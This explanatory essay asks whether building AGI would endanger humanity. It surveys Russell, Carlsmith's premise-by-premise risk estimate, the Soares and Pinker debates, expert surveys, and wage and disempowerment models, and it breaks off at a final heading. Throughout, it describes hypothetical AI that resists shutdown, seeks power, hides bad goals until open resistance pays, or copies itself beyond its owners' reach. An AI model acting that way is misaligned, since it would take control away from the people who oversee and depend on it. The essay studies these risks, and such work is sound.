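# Would success in building AGI endanger society and human survival?

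## What AGI means and why success is the worry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, at about human level or better. People disagree about exactly what counts as AGI, but several companies, including OpenAI, are trying to build it. Since the 1990s, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked his field, "What if we succeed?" Much of the worry about what would happen if AGI were built goes back to that question.

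Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and its first edition ended with a chapter that had that question as its title. He told Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, that he wasn't very worried at the time because he thought risky systems were a very long way off and researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they became apparent. He changed his mind on a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. Nobody had a roadmap to AI that equals humans in every respect, but he saw that one might emerge, and he began to work on how people would stay in control if it did. By February 2026 he was warning that the race between AI companies could risk human extinction, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*.

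### Why success is a different problem from failure

Russell worries about machines that would do more harm if they worked better. Most complaints about AI are instead about failures, such as a loan model that turns down people who would have repaid or a chatbot that invents a court case, and the usual remedy for those is a better system.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works well for chess, where winning is the whole objective. In the real world, people almost never manage to write down everything they care about, and the machine has no reason to protect what they leave out. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) gave the example of a machine that sets out to prevent climate change by eliminating its cause, humans.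 A weak machine with that objective would be a nuisance but a very capable one would be a catastrophe, because every gain in capability makes the original mistake more harmful.

Russell traces the broader worry to Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The reasoning is that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, and they are going to build something more intelligent than themselves. They therefore need a way to keep power, forever, over something more powerful than they are. This argument doesn't require the machine to become conscious or spiteful, since people set its objectives.

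This argument describes a problem but doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. It depends on intelligence converting fairly directly into power, and on machines having fixed objectives. Russell conceded in the 2024 talk that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't fit the second condition. They learn by imitating people, and he argued that they are likely to pick up human goals in the process and pursue them on their own account. The worry still applies, but it rests on a different and more speculative argument than the one about chess-like optimisers.

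Russell estimated the economic value of general AI to explain why people don't simply stop developing it. Suppose it raised everyone on Earth to a living standard that about the top eighth of Americans enjoy. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today (674 divided by 0.05), or $6.8 quadrillion if the change takes twenty years. This illustrates the incentive but is a poor forecast of growth, because it assumes that the machines can produce that growth and ignores politics. Even so, an investor who expected only a thousandth of the $13.5 quadrillion would still expect more than $13 trillion.

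Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build them to serve what people want, while starting out uncertain what that is. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. If the person in charge will block only the harmful actions, the machine can expect letting her decide to turn out at least as well as acting on its own guess. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Russell lists human irrationality among the open problems. He also doesn't think a solution would remove every danger. Somebody could deploy an unsafe system on purpose, or people could hand the running of civilisation to perfectly helpful machines and slowly become incapable of running it themselves.

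### What counts as AGI

The best-known working definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is performance at work that people pay for, so a machine could meet it without resembling a human mind. It could also meet it while being unable to do some jobs, but a tool that needs a person at every step would not qualify, however clever it is.

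Other definitions set different thresholds, such as the looser "generally smarter than humans" in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. The charter wording dates from 2018. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but did not define AGI, and wrote more about who would hold power over very capable systems. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summarized the change as "Less AGI, more power question".

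The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. He argued that molecular manufacturing and AGI would wreck the military balance between great powers. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle.

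The phrase reappeared about five years later. Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread it, describes how in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, partly because no real intelligence is totally general. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

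A general AI system can take up a task that nobody built it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI, by contrast, as a system that does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Russell gives the examples of a chess program, which plans very well but cannot remember, and a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan.

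Writers use "general-purpose AI" to mean different things. Russell uses it for systems that can quickly learn to do well at anything humans do well, which is close to AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for any model that can perform a variety of tasks, including the chatbots people already use. Two writers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether general-purpose AI exists.

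As of December 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. In 2024 Russell doubted that scaling up language models would lead to AGI, while his co-author Peter Norvig thought the basic template already existed. Norvig's view looks much stronger now. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* noted that some computer scientists think language models have already reached AGI.

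### The other terms

Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. For example, it would be better at chemistry than any living chemist and better at strategy than any living general.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples are an engineered plague that kills everyone and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Existential safety is work meant to keep AI from causing extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) distinguish it from ordinary safety work, such as keeping a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary safety work helps with existential safety only if its methods still work for much more powerful systems.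 Critch and Krueger warned that methods that don't could give people a false sense of security.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. King Midas is the standard example of getting it wrong. He asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and could not eat because his food turned to gold too. An aligned system can still do harm if the person it serves has terrible intentions.

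Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain AI systems that act against their interests, as when an agent has copied itself onto computers its owners can't reach. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". If a company spent an afternoon unable to shut down its model, that would count under the European definition but probably not under the report's. Loss of control can also be passive, when, without any AI resisting them, people come to rely on it for decisions they can no longer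 make themselves.

Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, deception, surveillance, lost work and deaths in war. One example is a hiring program that marks down women's applications. Some present harms come from systems that work as intended, such as a face-recognition system that accurately tracks dissidents, so present harms can't all be classed as "failure" and existential dangers as "success".

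A company can do passably on present harms and badly on existential safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had outside reviewers grade nine AI companies on both. The highest grade was a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, on which six companies got an F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers worked largely from public material, and four companies didn't answer the institute's survey, so the grades partly measure what companies choose to disclose.

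### Three claims that people run together

Someone who is "worried about AGI" may believe any of three claims. The disruption claim is that AGI would disrupt society even if it did exactly what its owners told it to do. The escape claim is that AGI could escape human control. The framing claim is that AI's dangers are best understood in terms of AGI's arrival. Many people hold all three, but none of the claims depends on the others.

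In his paper, Gubrud argued that AGI could disrupt society even if it stayed under human control. The automated war machine he described is dangerous because it obeys, and can be "ordered into action without delay or resistance". He expected wage labour to disappear and rival states to feel pressure to strike first. He knew the argument that machines would escape human control, but he was more frightened of powerful technology in the hands of states at war with each other.

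Some people fear that AI will escape human control but find the AGI framing of little use. Critch and Krueger argued that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning, so waiting for AGI would mean watching for the wrong thing. Russell partly agrees. He thinks AI's abilities are so uneven that there will be no single moment when it "exceeds human intelligence", and that by the time a system is fully general, it will be far beyond people in many areas.

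Someone could also accept the escape claim without the disruption claim. An economist might expect countries to adapt to obedient AGI about as well as they adapted to electricity, and still fear that one badly specified system in one laboratory could escape. An escape would itself disrupt society, so the disruption claim has to be limited to machines that obey. A developer could accept only the framing claim, judging every danger by reference to the arrival of AGI, and conclude after close examination that engineers will keep the machines obedient and markets will adjust. Russell was close to this view in the first textbook, where he asked the question and expected researchers to handle the answer.

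Keeping the claims separate matters because evidence for one is often not evidence for another. An agent's resistance to shutdown in a test is relevant to the claim about escape but not to the one about unemployment. A proof that "AGI" is hopelessly vague would refute the framing claim without affecting Critch and Krueger's argument.

Four groups now disagree about which parts of this to accept. Russell and others think that sufficiently general AI could end up pursuing goals that people can neither correct nor stop, possibly causing human extinction. A second group thinks that even obedient AGI would upset economies and governments, because its owners would no longer need other people's work. A third gives priority to the harm AI is already doing to people, and argues that talk of AGI draws attention and money away from it. The fourth sees AI as a normal technology, and expects it to matter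 a great deal, as electricity did, but to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

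## The view that general AI could escape human control

Turing told his 1951 audience to expect machines to take control, noting that they would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Most of the later argument is about whether a machine like that would meet this condition.

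Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that even a robot designed only to play chess could be dangerous. Unless its designers took special care, it would resist being shut down, because it can't win games while it is off, and it would try to acquire more computers, because they would help it play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012 and expanded it into a book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Russell linked the problem to the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. The bleakest version is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

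Carlsmith (2021) breaks the argument for this view into separate premises and puts a probability on each, which makes his version the easiest to examine. He wrote the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

### How people could lose control

The argument begins with companies building capable agents. By this Carlsmith means systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what they could do with more power over people. He expects companies to build such systems because so many useful jobs seem to need planning, though he allows that collections of specialised tools might do most of those jobs instead.

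These agents then turn out to have goals that nobody intended. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence would not necessarily give them better goals, because in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it cleverer makes it better at losing, but doesn't lead it to conclude that it ought to win or relieve poverty instead.

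The orthogonality thesis, which is sometimes overstated, concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Intelligence and good goals could still tend to go together in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. The thesis therefore removes one reason for reassurance, but it doesn't show that real machines will have bad goals. The argument for that relies on facts about training.

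Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its behaviour rather than writing goals into it, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Sometimes the score rewards behaviour the developers didn't want, which researchers call reward mis-specification. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is sceptical of the argument that general AI could escape human control but collects good examples of this problem. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

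Even when the score is right, a system can learn a goal that merely went along with high scores in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also picked up the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A better score would have fixed the tomato problem, but this one is harder to fix because the agent does well throughout training and the error appears only when its surroundings change.

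Yudkowsky and Soares think that this process will leave a superintelligence with goals that are alien to us, and that this is enough to doom us. Carlsmith (2025) doubts that alien goals are enough, and argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with such goals could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He thinks developers need a machine that behaves acceptably in the situations it will actually meet, which is still difficult but much easier than reproducing human values perfectly.

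The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Someone trying to cure malaria and someone trying to win a yacht race could both use a lot of money. Similarly, a machine with almost any long-term goal would be better able to achieve it with more computers, more influence and nobody able to turn it off. Bostrom also counts keeping one's present goals among these means, since an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones. People matter to such a machine only because they are in its way or have things it can use.

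Finally, people fail to correct the problem. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident, in which contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it, and if it is clever enough, it may behave well for years, until open resistance is worth the risk. Developers might also have doubts about a system and release it anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

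Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems would inevitably take control. He expects smaller failures first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and he expects people to respond with recalls, laws and perhaps bans. People have limited other technologies before, as when countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and scientists mostly avoided human cloning. The response could come too late if AI improves very fast, so the risk depends partly on whether AI can automate its own development.

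Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is much less hopeful about warnings. He thinks few systems will be able to do trillions of dollars of damage yet be unable to take over completely, so we may skip that stage. If a warning does come, he expects developers to carry on, much as some virologists kept making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory after Covid-19.

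### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's six premises cover the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true, and the last column gives the running product.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful planning agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
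| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some agents in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to say that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

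Carlsmith's total is the product of the probabilities he gives his premises, so changing one of them changes the total in proportion. If his 40% for the premise that safe agents are harder to build rose to 80%, the total would double to 10.3%. If it fell to 10%, the total would fall to 1.3%. People who disagree only about the difficulty of alignment can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of eight.

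The 65% estimate for possibility already looks too low, given what AI agents can now do. If we treat that premise as certain and keep the other estimates unchanged, the overall probability is 7.9%.

Carlsmith told readers not to treat his numbers as precise. With low and high guesses for every premise, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with, including his friends, already worried about it.

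Soares objects to Carlsmith's method as well as his answer. Carlsmith's report also has a shorter version with three premises, to which he assigns 65%, 35% and 20%, again giving about 5%. Soares assigns the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. He thinks that splitting an argument into many stages pushes the answer down, a mistake that he and Yudkowsky call the multi-stage fallacy. For example, someone who has no idea about any of the premises and assigns each one 50% would get 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six, despite having learned nothing new.

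Estimating the probability of the premise about humanity losing power also requires imagining a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, companies released dangerous systems and governments didn't stop them, which is a reason to expect less of their next attempt to prevent harm. People who answer from today's point of view will tend to give a number that is too low.

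Soares prefers to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires several separate successes, multiplying their probabilities makes it look unlikely, and the same 50% guesses that made catastrophe look improbable now make it look almost certain. Carlsmith found this framing helpful but didn't think it settled the matter. He argued that humanity could survive without every item on such a list, for example if alignment turns out to be easy. Some events also do require several things to happen. AI has to arrive and then defeat humanity, and a reasonable person could be unsure about each of those separately. He also pointed out that catastrophe could happen without all six of his premises being true, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the risk.

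I think of the calculation as more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them.

Soares and Carlsmith can see that most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from how hard they think alignment is and how well they expect people to respond. Soares objects that a long chain of assumptions makes a strong case look weak. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it makes the case for worrying about AI look stronger than it is. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him accusing people who worry about AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

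### Would a clever machine seek power?

Pinker's best-known objection is that intelligence is distinct from a wish to dominate. In a 2022 exchange about AI, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". He argued that humans have that drive because we evolved in competition with one another, and that nobody has to build it into a machine. Commenters in the Alignment Forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had missed instrumental convergence.

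They were right that the argument doesn't require machines to have a lust for domination. Pinker's separation of intelligence from motive is close to the orthogonality thesis, and it implies that intelligence brings neither a wish to dominate nor kindness. People still disagree about whether a machine with some other goal would seek power as a means to it.

In September 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". One of his reasons was that intelligence isn't a quantity that we can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence.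 He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human intelligence. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 they had disagreed about whether larger models would keep failing at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that they would, but the next model did such sums easily, and by 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. Alexander also argued that abilities tend to rise together in both animals and AI models, so the models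 that translate best also tend to be best at forecasting and writing sonnets.

Alexander has clearly had the stronger argument about the growth of AI's abilities. Pinker's point about experiments still has some force, because a machine that can prove theorems may still have to wait weeks for a cell culture, and that would slow down a takeover. But we can't infer from either point what the machine would be trying to do. In November, Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which began by ridiculing the ending of *AI 2027*. The two men are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, noted that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban.

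Thorstad's objection is more precise than Pinker's. He accepts that power would help agents with many different goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, let alone until humanity had lost all control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on machines caring so little about people that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power. Misalignment alone isn't enough, since a machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

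Thorstad doesn't think anyone has shown that training will produce such extreme indifference. The tomato and key examples come from very simple systems, and language models understand a good deal about morality. In a thought experiment of Russell's, a machine gives every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

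This is decent evidence against the old idea that a machine would follow its instructions with absurd literalness, but weaker evidence about what would guide a far more capable agent on a long task. A model can know what people consider right without being guided by that knowledge. A machine with bad goals would also have every reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad himself grants. Agents' behaviour at work is a better test than their answers to questions, and the record of that behaviour in 2026 is mixed.

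Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. In a simple illustration of the idea, an agent can either let people turn it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to an outcome that requires staying on. So for three quarters of these reward functions, the best plan is to avoid shutdown. If staying on gives the agent a hundred outcomes to choose from, the share rises to 99%.

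Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't establish the kind of power-seeking that would lead to catastrophe. The toy case helps show why one might agree. It counts every reward function equally, but developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train specifically for accepting shutdown. Keeping one's options open is also far less extreme than taking over the world. The mathematics does support the more modest claim that an agent won't necessarily accept shutdown just because nobody gave it a reason to resist.

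The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raised a different difficulty in 2025, which they call the timing problem, for the claim that a rational agent will protect its present goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and doesn't do what the goal requires. Once the agent drops the goal, not pursuing it is no longer irrational in this sense. For example, a medical student who stops wanting to be a doctor and leaves the course hasn't made a mistake about how to become a doctor. If this is right, rationality alone gives a machine no reason to stop people from changing its goals.

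The natural reply is that the agent still has its old goal before the change. If it can see the change coming, and it chooses actions by their long-run effect on its current goal, it will try to prevent the change. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, because they care about them now. The timing problem is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that every rational agent must guard its goals than to the fear that a far-sighted planner would. It also does not affect the rest of instrumental convergence, since a machine that does not resist changes to its goals could still find money and computers useful in the meantime.

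### What experts think the probability is

In the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

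A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower figures. Specialists debated for months with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

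Newer estimates still vary widely. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are less worried. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives their mean estimate in March 2026 as a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a much higher mean estimate of 50.5% before the speakers began, but these people had chosen to attend, so their estimate is weak evidence of what others think.

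Individual estimates differ even more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10%. He called the risk from existing models low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a way to align a superintelligence and wasn't close to one. In October Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a figure of 50% if someone builds superintelligence. According to Pinker, Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three. Yudkowsky says more than 95%, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, has said less than 0.01%.

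These numbers can't be compared directly because they are estimates of different things. Hubinger's is for everyone dying within a decade. Carlsmith's includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power by 2070. Irving's excludes the possibility that nobody builds AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly criticizes shifting definitions of "doom" but still considers the estimates useful for setting priorities.

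Even if the question were perfectly clear, nobody could check the answers. We can trust a weather forecaster who says 10% if it rains on about a tenth of such days. We have no past civilisations that built superintelligence to compare against, so nobody has a track record on this, and nothing justifies the precision of the figures. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls them "moods with decimal points", and Carlsmith's remark about his own mood rather supports him.

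The surveys show that the worry is common among people who build and study AI, including many who don't work at AI companies. That is a good reason to examine the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is right, because people can know how to train a neural network without having thought about whether it could escape control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Some of the low estimates may therefore come from people who have never encountered the argument, and some of the high ones come from people who spend their days with others who already accept it.

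## The view that even obedient AGI would upset economies and governments

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner told it to, most people would lose an old protection, which is that employers, governments and armies need them. Some economists and AI researchers think this loss alone could severely damage people's wages, and then their political power.

### How pay behaves when machines can do every task

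In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) split all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures needs very little, for example, and walking over rough ground needs a lot. Machines take on harder tasks as computing improves, and AGI arrives when they can do all of them.

Automation helps workers at first because tasks depend on one another. If machines do nine of the ten steps in making something, output depends on how fast people do the tenth, so their time becomes valuable. But the workers who used to do the other nine steps move into the tenth, which pushes its pay down. Once machines can do the tenth step too, an hour of human work is worth only as much as the machine time that could replace it.

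Automation can raise wages and then suddenly lower them. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital (machines, buildings and computers) as labour. Wages climb until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91%. If this is right, rising wages early in automation are a poor guide to later wages.

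Korinek and Suh also simulated four possible futures:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | They rise roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
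| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but a long tail stays human | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the 20-year scenario, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year while wages stay flat. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their model, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and ends at 0.5, a fall of nearly two thirds. Wages recover in the last scenario because investment eventually supplies so many machines that workers for the remaining tasks become scarce again.

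In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines long-run wages, assuming that some finite amount of compute (computing power) can replace a person in every kind of work and that the supply of compute keeps growing. An employer would then have no reason to pay a worker more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same job.

Suppose the compute to replace an hour of labour costs $20 today and gets 30% cheaper every year. The most an employer would pay for that hour is $14 after one year and $3.36 after five. A 40-hour week that used to pay $800 would then pay at most $134.

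The example assumes that the machine does the whole job as well as the person and that customers don't care which of them did it. It also assumes that employers are free to replace their staff and can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. If the law set a minimum wage of $10, the result would be unemployment instead of very low pay.

The example also assumes that the worker has no better work to switch to. In Restrepo's model, the limit on someone's pay is set by whichever of their tasks takes the most compute to replace. If automating a nurse's paperwork costs $3 an hour and automating her bedside work costs $40, she can drop the paperwork and still earn up to $40. The steady 30% fall is another assumption. In Restrepo's model, the limit eventually settles above zero because compute always has other valuable uses.

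Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If 1% of them moved to a region without AI and went on working in the old way, they would produce as much as they always had, so employers elsewhere would have to match that in pay to keep them.

Restrepo's model mostly agrees with Korinek and Suh's, though this result seems to contradict theirs. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, for a given level of technology, the wage after full automation equals the wage before any automation. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already earn more because of machines. A man who drives an excavator, for example, earns more than a man with a shovel. If excavators become self-driving, he can go back to the shovel, but only at much lower pay. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo,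 therefore doubt that workers would gain from a move from today's economy to full automation.

Restrepo's guarantee also fails if work needs something scarce besides compute and skill. People in the region without AI would have to outbid AI companies for land, energy and metals. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would also help people produce more energy and use land better.

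### What changes if some tasks stay human

The effect on pay depends on why people still do those tasks. Restrepo expects people to keep some jobs that aren't essential to economic growth, perhaps in hospitality, crafts or live performance. Machines could do these jobs, but people would do them more cheaply, so firms would use their compute elsewhere. People would stay employed, but their wages wouldn't keep rising, because firms would automate the jobs if workers asked for much more.

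Pay can keep rising for work that customers won't accept from a machine. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch because they are human and have to struggle. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies might reserve jobs such as priest and judge for people, and find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. In the $20 example, a therapist whose clients insist on a human wouldn't compete with compute at $3.36 an hour, but she would compete with everyone who had lost another job and retrained as a therapist, and her clients would need an income to pay her.

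Even if wages don't fall, they could become a tiny part of the economy. Suppose workers earn $60 trillion out of a world output of $100 trillion, and output then grows to $1,000 trillion while wages stay the same. Labour's share drops from 60% to 6%, and most of the rest goes to whoever owns the compute. Restrepo suggests sharing that income through a universal payment, or treating compute as a public resource like land. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also proposes insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs. Anthropic would be among the companies paying for such schemes. Amodei thinks there is "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss whatever anyone does.

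All of this describes where an economy would end up, but getting there could take a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than machines for decades at many visual tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Another of their reasons for expecting delay is now weaker. They pointed out in October 2025 that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16%, but newer models have since scored far higher. The cost of using AI is now a better reason to expect a slow transition than any lack of ability.

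### Why governments and firms might stop listening

Restrepo points out that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". He is writing about people's sense of purpose, but the point also applies to politics. People have some power over their rulers because they can bring the country to a halt by refusing to work, and they would lose that power if their work were no longer needed.

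Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of power has done more than voting to keep governments acting in their citizens' interests. Governments need taxpayers, so they have reason to educate people and let them prosper. They need soldiers, so they can't treat soldiers' families too badly. They also need police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI did all this work, governments would have less reason to treat people well, even if the constitution stayed the same.

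Governments that live on oil revenue can already pay their bills without taxing citizens much, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, so they have less need to listen to anyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It could ignore its citizens even more than an oil state can, because an oil state still needs people to protect its rulers, and AGI could do that job.

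Firms would also have less reason to listen to workers and customers. Strikes work because replacing the strikers is slow and expensive, and boycotts work because customers have money, most of which they earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies mostly have to make what people want. That pressure would weaken if AI companies buying chips and electricity became the main customers.

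Kulveit and colleagues think people as a whole could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster competitor, and a country that kept people in charge of its army would worry about a rival that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and giving the money to citizens would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed them. Culture might not protect people either. In the past, a community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to collapse, and the ideology disappeared with it. If machines did the work and spread the ideas, an ideology could last even if it was terrible for people.

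### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

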